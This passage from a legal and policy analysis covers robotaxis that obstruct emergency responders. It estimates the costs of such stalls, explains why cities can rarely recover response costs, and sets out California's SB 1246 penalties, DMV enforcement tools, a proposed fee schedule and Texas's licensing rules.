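|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 9 minutes in all: $20 | 30 minutes: $67 |
| Vehicle | Ambulance at $200 an hour: $10 | Patrol car at $20 an hour: $10 |
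| Total | $30 | $77 |

The vehicle rates are guesses, but tripling them would add only $20 to either total. A thousand half-hour relocations a year would cost a city $77,000, just over a quarter of the cost of one Highway Patrol post. At the same rate, the time San Francisco's dispatchers spent on calls to Waymo's hotline during the blackout was worth about $350 in total.

These sums don't include the work the officer would otherwise have been doing. On a quiet night that may be very little, but during a shooting or a freeway evacuation, someone else has to wait for help.

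They also leave out other people's time, which can easily be worth more than the crew's. Waymo cars delayed one Muni vehicle by 41 minutes during the blackout. If it had 50 people on board and an hour of each person's time was worth $20, the delay cost them nearly $700.

### A small chance of a very large cost

Cardiac arrest provides one of the clearest published links between treatment delay and survival. In *Predicting Survival From Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Mary Larsen and colleagues (1993) fitted an equation for survival to 1,667 cases from King County, Washington, measuring all times from the patient's collapse.

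Survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × minutes to CPR − 1.1 × minutes to the first shock − 2.1 × minutes to advanced care

If a bystander starts CPR after two minutes and an ambulance brings a defibrillator and advanced care after seven, the equation gives a 40% chance of survival. If a robotaxi delays the ambulance by three minutes, the chance falls to about 30%.

Few ambulances are on their way to such a patient. If one blocked ambulance in 500 is, three-minute blocks would cause about one death per 5,200 blocks. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. On that basis, the average medical cost of a block is about $2,500, more than 80 times the cost of the staff and the ambulance.

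The one-in-500 figure is a guess. At one in 5,000, the medical cost would still be about $250. At either rate, almost no blockages would harm anyone, which is consistent with what Austin's ambulance service reported after the March 2026 shooting.

The equation has serious limits. Its data are more than 30 years old and come from a county with an unusually good ambulance service. The researchers chose patients with heart disease and a rhythm that a shock can correct, who were relatively likely to survive. The straight-line decline can't continue for long, and patients who got help sooner may have differed in other ways. Firefighters with a defibrillator often arrive before the ambulance. When they do, a blocked ambulance delays only the advanced care, and the loss is about six percentage points. But the estimate also leaves out strokes, severe bleeding and people trapped in fires, so the total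 could be higher or lower. The crew's wages would be the larger cost only under fairly extreme assumptions.

### Why the city can't just send a bill

In most of the United States, a public body can't recover the cost of emergency services from the party whose negligence made them necessary unless a statute allows it. Lawyers call this the free public services doctrine. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, stated it in the much-cited case *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway Company* (1983).

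On March 31, 1981, four tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The fire department evacuated people, in some places up to a mile from the train. Flagstaff sued the railroad for $41,954.81 to cover overtime, emergency equipment, medical staff and food for the evacuees.

The city lost. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that taxes already spread the cost of emergency services, and that this was "neither irrational nor unfair". Companies and their insurers didn't expect such bills, and a new liability would upset their plans. He acknowledged the force of the argument that the party best able to prevent an accident should pay for it, but he left the choice between the railroad and the taxpayer to legislators because it was a matter of fiscal policy. Legislators already knew about the problem, since their governments were paying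 the bills.

Insurance Journal (2011) gives a further argument, that a city which has already collected taxes for its fire service would be collecting twice.

These arguments are weaker for robotaxis than for a derailment. Taxes pay for a limited number of crews, and a fleet that regularly stalls uses up crew time that taxpayers bought for other purposes. Driverless taxi companies have also had only a few years to form settled expectations. Theresa Rutherford, president of a union that represents more than 60,000 Northern California city and county workers, said in a statement released by Senator Dave Cortese that she wanted to stop companies from being able to "shift the costs of malfunctioning technology onto local governments". But Kennedy's point about leaving fiscal policy to legislators applies equally to robotaxis, and an operator's lawyers would surely rely on it.

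Courts have applied the doctrine to much larger emergencies. After the utility Con Edison negligently caused a 25-hour blackout, New York City tried to recover the extra wages of police, fire, sanitation and hospital staff. New York's highest court rejected the claim. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, recounted that ruling in *County of Erie v. Colgan Air, Inc.* (2013) and applied the same rule to a fatal airliner crash near Buffalo. A claim for the crews' time in San Francisco's blackout would face the same rule, whether the city sued PG&E or Waymo.

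California follows Flagstaff too. In the California Court of Appeal's *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), a county sought more than $700,000 for policing protesters who had deliberately blocked roads to the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and it recovered nothing. A city would probably struggle even more to recover its costs when a robotaxi blocks its streets by mistake.

### Where the rule gives way

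Kennedy listed several exceptions. A government can recover its costs where a statute or regulation allows it, where recovery is needed to fulfill the purpose of federal legislation, where the government clears up a public nuisance, or where it spends money to protect its own property.

The property exception is the simplest. The Wyoming Supreme Court's *The State of Wyoming v. Black Hills Power, Inc* (2015) concerned a wildfire that a power company had allegedly started. The state had spent about $5.2 million fighting it. The court held that Wyoming generally couldn't recover the cost of firefighting, but might recover what it had spent to protect its own land, which made up about 9,900 of the 61,000 acres burned. That amount could be difficult to work out, because firefighters may have to put out a fire on private land to save the public land beside it.

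A city can also sue for damage to its property, like any other owner. If a robotaxi ruins a fire hose, the fire department can claim for the hose, though probably not for the hour its crew spent dealing with the car. The doctrine shouldn't stop a private utility from suing over a broken pole or cable, because the utility isn't a government spreading its costs through taxes, but it would still have to prove fault.

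The nuisance exception is probably less useful against robotaxis than it looks. The Buffalo crash didn't count as a nuisance because it was a single accident, and a nuisance involves "continuity or recurrence". The court also distinguished a government that does its own job, by responding to an emergency, from one that does somebody else's, by cleaning up an owner's mess. A city could argue that robotaxi stalls recur, and that moving a broken-down taxi is its owner's job. That may well be the city's best argument, but in California the city still wouldn't recover any money, because the Abalone court held that the general nuisance statutes let a government stop a nuisance but not collect damages.

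In that case, San Luis Obispo also relied on a law that makes owners pay for removing an "encroachment" from a road. The court rejected this because the law defined an encroachment as a "structure or object", and protesters are human beings. A robotaxi with nobody in it is an object, so the law could arguably cover one that stalls, though legislators presumably had fences and signs in mind and nobody seems to have tried the argument.

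Alaska has been less strict. In 1999 its supreme court revived several cities' claims for municipal services diverted to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, according to ELR's *Kodiak Island Borough v. Exxon Corp* (1999). San Francisco's complaint about its dispatchers also concerns diverted services, but few cities could count on another court following Alaska's.

In Arizona, by contrast, the Legislature's *Declaration of statewide concern; prohibition of emergency response services fees; exceptions* bars cities and counties from billing anyone for police or fire services at a motor vehicle incident. They can still charge for damage to their property and for ambulance services. Phoenix, one of Waymo's larger markets, therefore couldn't pass its own ordinance to bill the company for police and fire responses to these incidents.

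### Statutes that do make somebody pay

California lets public agencies recover response costs in several situations, none of which its legislators designed for a stalled robotaxi.

Drunk driving is the best-known case in which the person responsible pays for the emergency response. Under the California Government Code's *Costs Of Emergency Response* (2009), an impaired driver whose negligence causes an incident owes the cost of the response, including the salaries of the people who attend. Insurance can't cover the bill. The California Government Code's *California § 53155*, which legislators last amended in 2004, limits the bill to $12,000 per incident. The City of Irvine cites the law to explain why it bills people after drunk-driving arrests. The law also covers "intentionally wrongful conduct", which it defines as conduct meant to injure a person or property. A software fault involves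 neither impairment nor intent to injure.

A section on closed areas comes closer. Under the text FindLaw lists as current in January 2026, a person who drives onto a flooded and barricaded road owes the cost of removing the vehicle and anyone in it. The agency doesn't have to show that the driver meant to do wrong. Waymo's May 2026 recall over standing water suggests that such a case could arise. The operator would probably argue that it isn't "a person who drives". That argument seems weak for a company whose product does the driving, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

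The rule for other closed areas is harder to use. Roping off an area is enough to show that it's closed, so the caution tape on Clay Street in 2023 would seem to qualify. But the person has to enter "intentionally, knowingly, and willfully", or enter an area that a reasonable person should have known was closed. The bill covers only rescuing people and removing an inoperable vehicle, so an empty car that drives through the tape and out again would cost its operator nothing under this section.

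Negligent fires can produce much larger bills. California's *Health and Safety Code section 13009* makes anyone who negligently sets a fire liable for the cost of firefighting, rescue and emergency medical services. It applies in cities as well as wildland, and the California Attorney General concluded in *Opinion No. 95-605* (1995) that it applies even if the fire never leaves the owner's property. Employers can also face claims. California's state fire agency sought about $12.2 million from an organisation whose employee had allegedly been negligent at a camp, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *New developments in California wildfire law*.

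If an operator's negligence caused a robotaxi battery to catch fire, the city could probably use this law to recover the cost of putting the fire out. The operator of a car that only blocked a fire engine would owe nothing under it, even if the delay let the fire grow, because the car didn't start the fire.

Cities can sometimes write their own cost-recovery rules. The City of Los Angeles recovers the cost of fires on land that violates its fire-safety rules, including the cost of work by its police and its water and power department. Few cost-recovery rules explicitly cover utility staff, so this one is worth copying.

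### When a responder is hurt

A firefighter injured at work normally receives workers' compensation, whoever was at fault. But under the firefighter's rule, which also covers police officers, responders generally can't sue over the negligence that brought them to the scene.

The California Court of Appeal's *Kelhi v. Fitzpatrick* (1994) is close to a robotaxi case. A highway patrol officer was riding his motorcycle on a freeway when two tires broke off a truck ahead. He braked to protect the traffic behind him and had begun directing the truck to the roadside when the loose tires hit him. He couldn't recover damages from the defendants because dealing with a defective vehicle was part of his job.

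The rule doesn't cover separate misconduct after the responder arrives, as *Hodges v. Yarian* (1997) explains. *California Civil Code § 1714.9* also allows a claim if someone acted carelessly after they knew, or should have known, that a responder was there. The public employer can then recover the workers' compensation and wages it has paid.

If a stalled robotaxi lurches into an officer walking up to it, the operator could argue that the malfunction was the reason he was there, as with the truck's tires. The officer's claim would be much stronger if he had already phoned the hotline, because the operator would have known he was beside the car. This is another reason to call before approaching. An officer hit by a robotaxi while directing traffic at a house fire has a stronger claim still, because the fire, not the robotaxi, brought him to the scene.

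*Rattary v. Favro* shows how slow such a claim can be. A driver crashed into a fire engine, and another vehicle then hurt the firefighters who were helping him. They said he had ignored their directions. The trial court first threw the case out under the firefighter's rule. The case later went to trial, and in 2023 an appeals court ordered a new trial. The fire district brought its own claim in *Moraga-Orinda Fire District v. Brian Favro*.

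The exception doesn't cover injuries caused by other responders. In *Calatayud v. State of California*, the California Supreme Court held that it didn't apply when one agency's officer injured another's during an arrest. A firefighter hit by a robotaxi that a police officer was driving would probably have no claim against the police, though the robotaxi operator might still be liable if the car malfunctioned.

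### What a delayed patient would have to prove

A patient would have to show that the operator was careless, that its car held up the ambulance, and that the delay caused the harm. The 2023 dispute over Cruise and the injured pedestrian stalled on the second point. The operator also holds most of the evidence about why its car stopped, and a patient may never find out that a robotaxi was involved.

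Causation is usually the hardest part. Civil courts ordinarily ask whether the delay more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50%. The cardiac patient's chance of survival fell from 40% to about 30%. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 696 would die, and about 96 of them would have lived without the delay. The chance that the delay caused any one of these deaths is therefore 96 in 696, or about 14%.

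The family would almost certainly lose, as would the family of every other patient in the same position, so an operator could cause those 96 deaths without owing any damages. Some states allow claims for a lost chance of survival, but mostly against doctors. A 40-minute delay like the one in San Francisco's blackout would be easier to link to a death, depending on the patient's condition.

Suing the ambulance service instead is also difficult. According to Fire Engineering's *Death of the Public Duty Doctrine*, many courts hold that a public agency owes its duty to the public at large, so the patient must show that the agency owed them a specific duty.

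### Two precedents from drones

In January 2025, Peter Akemann's drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. A federal judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and he had to pay about $156,000, KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025) reported. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) lists a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. The restitution covered the repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County paid Quebec for the plane during the four days it couldn't fly.

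About $81,000 of Akemann's restitution went to the county fire department and $64,000 to the government of Quebec, according to Newser's *Drone-Flying Exec Is Going to Prison for 'Sheer Stupidity'*. When he agreed to plead guilty, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California put the repairs at $65,169 or more (*Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, 2025). More than half of the restitution was therefore for emergency equipment standing idle, a kind of cost that cities usually can't recover from a negligent company.

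But the money came through a criminal conviction and a plea agreement in which Akemann promised full restitution. Prosecutors could point to one person who had recklessly flown into closed airspace, and it would be much harder to find such a person behind a robotaxi's software fault. The restitution also didn't cover the water the plane didn't drop during those four days, presumably because nobody could say which houses it would have saved.

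The other precedent is the California Legislature's *SB 807* (2016), which protects local agencies and their staff from liability for damaging a drone that is interfering with firefighting, emergency medical work, or search and rescue. It also covers volunteers and private companies working under a local agency's authority. It doesn't list ordinary police work, and it can't override the federal law against destroying aircraft, so a fire crew that shot down a drone could owe the owner nothing and still be prosecuted.

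SB 807 covers only aircraft, so it wouldn't protect a firefighter who knocks the sensors off a robotaxi while pushing it away from a hydrant, even if the car obstructed the crew far more than a drone would.

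## Making the operator pay

A human driver in California who fails to yield to a fire engine can expect a $490 fine. If a driverless car does the same, a police officer can report it, but the report carries no fine. Regulators and cities have other ways to make an operator pay, though some bring the city no money.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who gets the money | What it mainly discourages |
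|---|---|---|---|
| Parking ticket | A car parked or stopped illegally | The city | Careless stops |
| Notice of noncompliance | An officer sees a traffic violation | Nobody | Repeated violations that might cost the company its permit |
| Permit restriction | The DMV finds a danger or a breach of its rules | Nobody, though the company loses fares | Faults serious enough to attract the regulator |
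| Duty to send staff (California, from July 2028) | A crash, a stuck car or an official's request | Nobody, though the company pays the wages | Leaving the work to responders |
| Civil penalty (California, from July 2028) | Not sending a technician, or a long obstruction after an official asks for one | The city or county that sues | Slow help |
| Per-incident fee | A responder has to deal with a car | The responder's agency | Every stall, however short |

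No city seems to charge operators a per-incident fee yet. The closest existing charge is the parking ticket, which is issued to the vehicle and so doesn't need a driver. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, worth $957,008, or about $115 each, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026).

The fines haven't stopped the violations. Figures in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) imply that weekly tickets rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. The fleet also grew, so the number of tickets per car may not have risen. The fines come to about $800 per car over a year and a half for a fleet of some 1,200 cars, which a taxi company can easily treat as a running cost.

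### From the roadside to the regulator

California's notice of noncompliance deals with moving violations. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure.

1. A peace officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law. The officer may tell the company's remote staff that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the address in the company's first responder interaction plan.
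3. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it.
4. If the car's driving led the officer to believe that it might injure someone, the officer can mark the notice for priority review. The company then has 24 hours.

The DMV can ask for video and driving data. If a company forwards a notice late, it may lose its permit or have it restricted, but there is no set penalty for the violation itself. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), receiving one doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice.

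The DMV gives July 1, 2026 as the start date. The California State Assembly paper gives January 1, but that can't be right, because the statute made the notices depend on DMV regulations that weren't final until late April. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the notices police have issued since.

The Miami Herald explains that notices go to the manufacturer because it can correct the car's hardware and software. Fining a passenger or a remote assistant would fix neither. But critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line pointed out that the 2024 law didn't specify what would happen to a company that received a notice, and the DMV's rules still leave that to the department's judgement.

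The DMV also gets the notice through the company accused in it. Under the statute, the 72 hours start when the officer issues the notice, but the DMV counts them from when the company receives it. If an officer leaves the notice in the glove box of an empty car, the company could argue that it didn't receive the notice until someone found it. An officer can avoid this argument by telling the remote staff about the notice and writing down the time. It also makes sense to keep a copy and email it to the DMV.

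Firefighters see many of the worst obstructions, but they normally can't issue notices because they aren't peace officers. A fire captain who wants a notice issued needs a police officer to have seen the violation too.

### Restricting the permit

By June 2026, the DMV had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. The agency revoked Pony.ai's permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, and later let the company return with safety drivers.

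The voluntary 50% fleet cut that the DMV negotiated with Cruise in August 2023 shows the benefits and limits of a smaller fleet. Half as many cars should cause roughly half as many blockages, and the cut took effect without a long legal fight. But it didn't change how the remaining cars behaved, and less than two months later one of them dragged a pedestrian.

The DMV can now impose such limits without the company's agreement. It can shrink a fleet in one area, restrict the hours, roads or weather in which it runs, or require a person in the car. The California State Assembly paper explains that the company has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem to get a restriction lifted. This requirement gives the company a reason to fix the fault, which a flat fine may not do.

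In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The company then stopped using freeways nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

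No parking ticket has had an effect like that. But a restriction also hurts passengers, and it doesn't compensate a city whose ambulance was delayed. The city also can't impose one itself and has to persuade the DMV, which will probably act only on a serious or repeated problem.

### What SB 1246 adds in 2028

Senator Cortese's SB 1246, which takes effect on July 1, 2028, gives California cities rules they can enforce themselves. The final text on GovBuddy requires an operator to dispatch a local incident technician immediately when it learns that one of its cars has crashed, got stuck or blocked a road, or when a dispatcher or other emergency response official asks. The technician must have the authority and ability to drive the car away or tow it.

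Traffic and parking officers will also be able to ask for a technician. Utility crews aren't on the list, so they should still go through a 911 dispatcher.

In a fleetwide failure, the operator must immediately tell the affected cities where its cars are and what state they are in. With that information, dispatchers would have known which streets to avoid during the San Francisco blackout. The operator must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars its remote staff can't recover.

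The law also changes several smaller things.

- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a license valid in California. This doesn't apply to remote assistants, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines.
- Operators must acknowledge an emergency geofencing message within two minutes.
- Operators must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to run at once.
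- Every quarter, operators must give the DMV their technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summaries for each company.

A separate rule for vehicles without a steering wheel or other manual controls requires that remote staff be able to move the vehicle as an official directs, shut it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that the official can push it. The company's staff keep the remote control and an official has to ask them to use it, although SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* could give the impression that officials will have their own.

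As in the rule on emergency phone lines, the "or" might let a company satisfy the rule with only one of the three. But if remote staff can't get the vehicle moved, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck. The DMV can't permit a vehicle that doesn't meet the rule.

### Two penalties and a 30-minute clock

A city attorney or county counsel can sue an operator for up to $5,000 each time it breaks the rules on sending technicians and reporting fleetwide failures. The penalty for obstructing or interfering with emergency or police work for more than 30 minutes is up to $10,000 per vehicle. The city or county that brings the case keeps the money.

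The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician. A car could therefore block a fire station for 20 minutes before anyone asks, and the company would still have the full 30 minutes. Crews should ask for a technician on the first call, even if they hope to move the car themselves, and have dispatch record the time.

A caller on hold hasn't made a request yet, so the 53-minute wait during the blackout might not have counted toward the time limit at all. These penalties don't cover the rule that operators must answer within 30 seconds, which is in a different part of the code. SFCTA's summary, which puts the fine for "other violations" at up to $5,000, is too broad.

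Here is how the $10,000 penalty would have applied to some of the obstructions described earlier if the law had been in force where they happened.

| Case | Length | Would the penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car in Truck 5's place, San Francisco, 2023 | 30 seconds before the crew parked elsewhere | No |
| Waymo in front of an ambulance, Austin, 2026 | Under three minutes | No |
| Waymo near the gas explosion, Dallas, 2026 | About three and a half minutes | No |
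| Waymo outside Engine 2's station, San Francisco, 2023 | More than eight minutes | No |
| Cruise car behind a battalion chief, San Francisco, 2023 | 20 minutes | No |
| Waymo near the grass fire, Redwood City, 2025 | Reportedly about 30 minutes | Probably not, as an officer moved it |
| Waymo in front of an ambulance, San Francisco blackout, 2025 | 40-minute delay | Possibly |

In the blackout case, city staff first called Waymo about the car at 5:28 p.m. If that call counted as a request for a technician, the penalty would apply only if the car was still in the way after 5:58. Even then, a court would have to consider whether circumstances beyond Waymo's control had contributed, and Waymo would surely cite the power cut.

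The threshold leaves out nearly everything fire crews have complained about, including the cases most likely to hurt someone. The $5,000 penalty covers short obstructions only if the company fails to send a technician. In Austin, Waymo could have complied even if its technician had arrived after the police officer parked the car.

The duty to send someone may do more good than either penalty. It applies however short the obstruction is, and the operator pays wages for every unnecessary trip. It can avoid that expense by making its cars stall less often or by getting them moving remotely. The law would be stronger if it also fined operators for answering the phone late.

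### How the bill got weaker

The version of March 24, 2026 was much tougher, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows.

| | March version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | At the scene within 10 minutes | Dispatched immediately, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Remote staff | At least one for every three passenger vehicles | No ratio |
| Blocking traffic | $1,000 after five minutes if the car can drive, $5,000 after 30 minutes | Nothing, unless the company fails to send a technician |
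| Blocking an emergency | $10,000, with no minimum time | Up to $10,000, more than 30 minutes after a request |
| Control at the vehicle | An emergency steering wheel | Remote controls for vehicles without manual ones |
| Three violations | Grounds for suspending or changing the permit | No such rule |

In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, Senator Dave Cortese promised responders a contact at the scene within 10 minutes. Industry opponents replied that a technician might need more than an hour to reach a truck on a remote highway. In May the limit became 20 minutes, to be met at least 90% of the time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis. The ratio fell to one in five. Both the time limit and the ratio had been removed by the time the bill passed.

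In their analysis, Assembly Transportation Committee staff recommended dropping the ratio and adding the 30-minute threshold. They thought unpredictable traffic would make companies miss a fixed arrival time. That objection is reasonable for a 10-minute limit across the whole state, but weaker for a 90% target in city centres, where ambulance services work to similar targets in the same traffic.

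Dropping the ratio of one assistant for every three cars was probably right, because it would have required 1,000 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, where Waymo has about 70. The committee's staff cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervise automated vehicles best when they watch about five at once. But a person who answers occasional questions can serve far more cars than one who watches them continuously. A limit on how long cars and responders wait for an answer would deal with the problem directly.

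The loss of the original $10,000 penalty matters more, because it would have covered an obstruction like the one in Austin. There were good reasons not to fine a company that much for every short stop, but the Legislature could have kept a smaller penalty for such stops.

### Charging as cities do for false alarms

Cities have long dealt with machines that summon the police unnecessarily. Well over 90% of burglar alarm calls in the US are false, according to Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police published by the Justice Department. Many cities charge for repeated false alarms. Texas law, for example, lets a city charge once an address has had more than three in 12 months. The maximum charge is $50 per false alarm at first, rising to $75 and then $100 as the number grows.

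Some cities go further and use verified response, where police attend an ordinary burglar alarm only after a guard, a witness or a camera has confirmed that something is wrong. Salt Lake City adopted it in 2000, and the number of alarm calls its police attended fell by about 90%. That saved a lot of police time, but the drop mostly reflects the decision not to attend, so it doesn't show that the alarms became more reliable. The effect of fees is also hard to isolate, because cities often introduce them along with permits and other rules.

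Verified response would suit the calls about sleeping passengers in San Francisco in 2022. The operator could send its own technician to knock on the window, and call 911 only if the passenger seemed ill or didn't wake up. Verified response wouldn't work for a car blocking an ambulance, because the crew can't wait for someone to confirm that the car is there.

Fees could cover those cases, but the Texas schedule needs two changes to fit robotaxis. The number of free incidents should grow with the fleet, because a fleet of 1,200 cars would soon use up three. Operators should also pay a fee from the first time a car obstructs an emergency crew. A schedule might look like this.

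| Incident in one city over 12 months | Fee |
|---|---|
| First three interventions per 100 cars | None |
| Next three per 100 cars | $100 each |
| Any further interventions | $200 each |
| Any obstruction of an emergency vehicle or crew | $2,500 each, with no free allowance |

The $100 fee would cover the $77 estimated earlier for a half-hour relocation and leave $23 for paperwork. The $2,500 fee matches the higher estimate of the average medical cost of blocking an ambulance. The lower estimate was $250, so a city might start with a smaller fee.

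If responders in a city with 1,200 robotaxis dealt with 100 ordinary stalls and 10 emergency obstructions in a year, the operator would owe $34,200, or less than $30 a car. The first 36 stalls would be free, the next 36 would cost $3,600 and the other 28 would cost $5,600. The obstructions would add $25,000.

This amount wouldn't pay for even one full-time technician. If the estimates are right, it is still about right, because the company should spend no more on preventing stalls than the harm they cause. But the fees leave out most of the delay to other traffic. A city could add a charge for each minute that a car blocks a bus or tram.

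The fee should depend on the obstruction, no matter who clears it. If a company paid only when an officer took the wheel, it could save money by keeping officers out of its cars. The company should also be able to appeal without going to court, as people can with a parking ticket. SB 1246 requires a lawsuit, and few city attorneys will want to spend weeks in court over a penalty of $5,000 or $10,000.

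California cities probably couldn't adopt such a schedule on their own. The state controls most traffic rules, and courts rarely let a city bill for emergency services unless a statute allows it. SB 1246 leaves cities' other enforcement powers unchanged but doesn't authorize them to adopt a schedule like this.

### Who can prevent a stall most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a stuck robotaxi, that is usually the operator. One software update can change how thousands of cars behave at a dark traffic signal, while a city would have to train every crew to deal with stuck cars. But the operator shouldn't bear the whole cost if a utility could have warned it of a power cut, or if a road crew left its cones in a misleading pattern.

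A fee also lets the company choose how to fix the problem. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) that the bill imposed arbitrary rules instead of setting performance standards. It was objecting to the 10-minute limit and the staffing ratio, both since dropped. Its argument supports fees, because a company that never blocks an ambulance would pay nothing, however few people it employed.

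Opponents also worry about slowing down a safer technology. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. If penalties kept those cars off the road and people drove instead, more people might get hurt. This is a serious argument against a broad ban or an enormous fine, but it has little force against $30 a car.

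Federal law could block some of these rules. The Assembly's staff noted that states generally can't set vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones. The emergency steering wheel requirement, since dropped, was the most exposed to that challenge. Of the remaining rules, the one on neutral and shut-off controls is the closest to a design standard, so an operator would probably challenge it first. Penalties for failing to send a technician seem safer because they regulate what a company does after its car stops. But in February 2026, members of Congress introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which in its April version would have overridden all state and local laws on autonomous vehicles. Wording that broad could remove the penalties too.

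The groups on each side also had money or jobs at stake. SEIU California, the union that sponsored SB 1246, argued that robotaxis replace American drivers and that the new remote jobs should therefore be in the United States. That argument has little to do with how fast a car gets out of an ambulance's way. SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* argues on safety grounds that responders shouldn't serve as roadside assistance for company fleets.

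The law also requires an outside contractor that supplies technicians to employ at least 50 of them or use a towing company that already works with a public agency. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called the 50-person rule "seemingly arbitrary" and warned that it might exclude a small tow company nearby. The rule could create steadier jobs, which would suit a union, but a blocked fire crew needs the technician who can arrive soonest.

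Cities' interest in the bill is mainly financial. The League of California Cities, which lobbies for them, said the bill would keep taxpayers from paying to move stalled cars (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). But taxpayers will still pay for most stalls, because a city gets money only if it sues and wins.

Aurora, Kodiak, Nuro, Tesla, Zoox and the industry's trade association all opposed the bill. They wanted the state to see how the 2026 rules worked before adding more. That was a fair request in April, when the DMV hadn't finished those rules, and in practice they got a two-year delay. By July 2028 the DMV should have two years of immobilisation reports, enough to check whether it made sense to start penalties at 30 minutes.

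## How Texas, the US government and other countries assign the duty

Texas police can ticket a driverless car, and its operator has to pay. California police can't do this for moving violations. But Texas sets no deadline for answering responders' calls, and its cities can't set one. Other governments divide these duties differently. Their laws are easiest to compare by who must answer a responder's call, who must come to the scene, who can order a stop, and who pays.

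### Texas: a licence and a filed plan

The Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807* in 2025, nine months before a Waymo blocked the ambulance in Austin. Since May 28, 2026, a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver has needed an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV). It must also file a plan for responders with the Department of Public Safety. Operating without either is a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

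The plan covers much less than California's 15 headings. It has to explain how to reach a "fleet support specialist", how to remove and tow the vehicle safely, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The company can add any other hazards it thinks responders should know about. The specialist has to be available whenever the vehicle is operating, but the law doesn't define "available", so a company that left a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes, as Waymo did in San Francisco, could argue that it had complied.

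After a collision, the law requires an autonomous vehicle, or someone acting for it, to carry out a driver's ordinary legal duties, but it doesn't require anyone to attend when the vehicle gets stuck.

The authorisation is free and never expires. To get it, a company mostly has to state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and insurance, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The Texas DMV must approve any complete application, so the process is closer to registration than to a driving test.

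However, companies must list every vehicle in a public register. On its first day, the register showed 577 Waymos and 42 Teslas in the state, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). It was the first official count of Tesla's Texas fleet. Companies don't have to report where each car operates, so a fire chief still can't tell how many are in one city.

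### How Texas can suspend an operator

The Texas DMV can act against a dangerous vehicle, but the process has several steps.

1. The department sends the company its evidence and allows a reasonable time to fix the problem.
2. If the company doesn't certify that it has fixed it, the department decides to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department then has 10 days to finish it. The decision takes effect only after this.
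4. The company has another 10 days to ask for a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company gets its authorisation back automatically.

A company can therefore keep operating for up to 20 days after the department decides to suspend it, on top of the time it had to fix the problem. According to the Texas DMV's web page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the 60 days start when the department requests a hearing, but under the law they start from the final decision.

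The department can suspend a company immediately only for failing to update or supply its documents. Suspending one over a dangerous car takes longer. When Dallas asked for a fast way to suspend operators, the department replied that it can demand current documents within five days if it suspects a safety problem. This allows an immediate suspension only if the company fails to send them.

The Texas DMV also has a high threshold for action. Its *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) tells police that the department can act only if a vehicle's operation could cause serious bodily injury, which means death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or the lasting loss of a bodily function.

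The Austin blockage would probably have fallen short, since the ambulance service said it had no significant effect on patient care. The Dallas gas explosion happened on the first day Texas could enforce its rules, but there is no public evidence that the Waymo in the street delayed anyone who could have saved the victims. A regulator could argue that a company whose cars keep blocking ambulances will eventually contribute to a death. That argument is harder to make in Texas, where the legal test is whether a particular vehicle is unsafe and the department has said it regulates vehicles individually, not as a fleet, so a software fault that delays a hundred ambulances by two minutes each may not make any one car dangerous enough.

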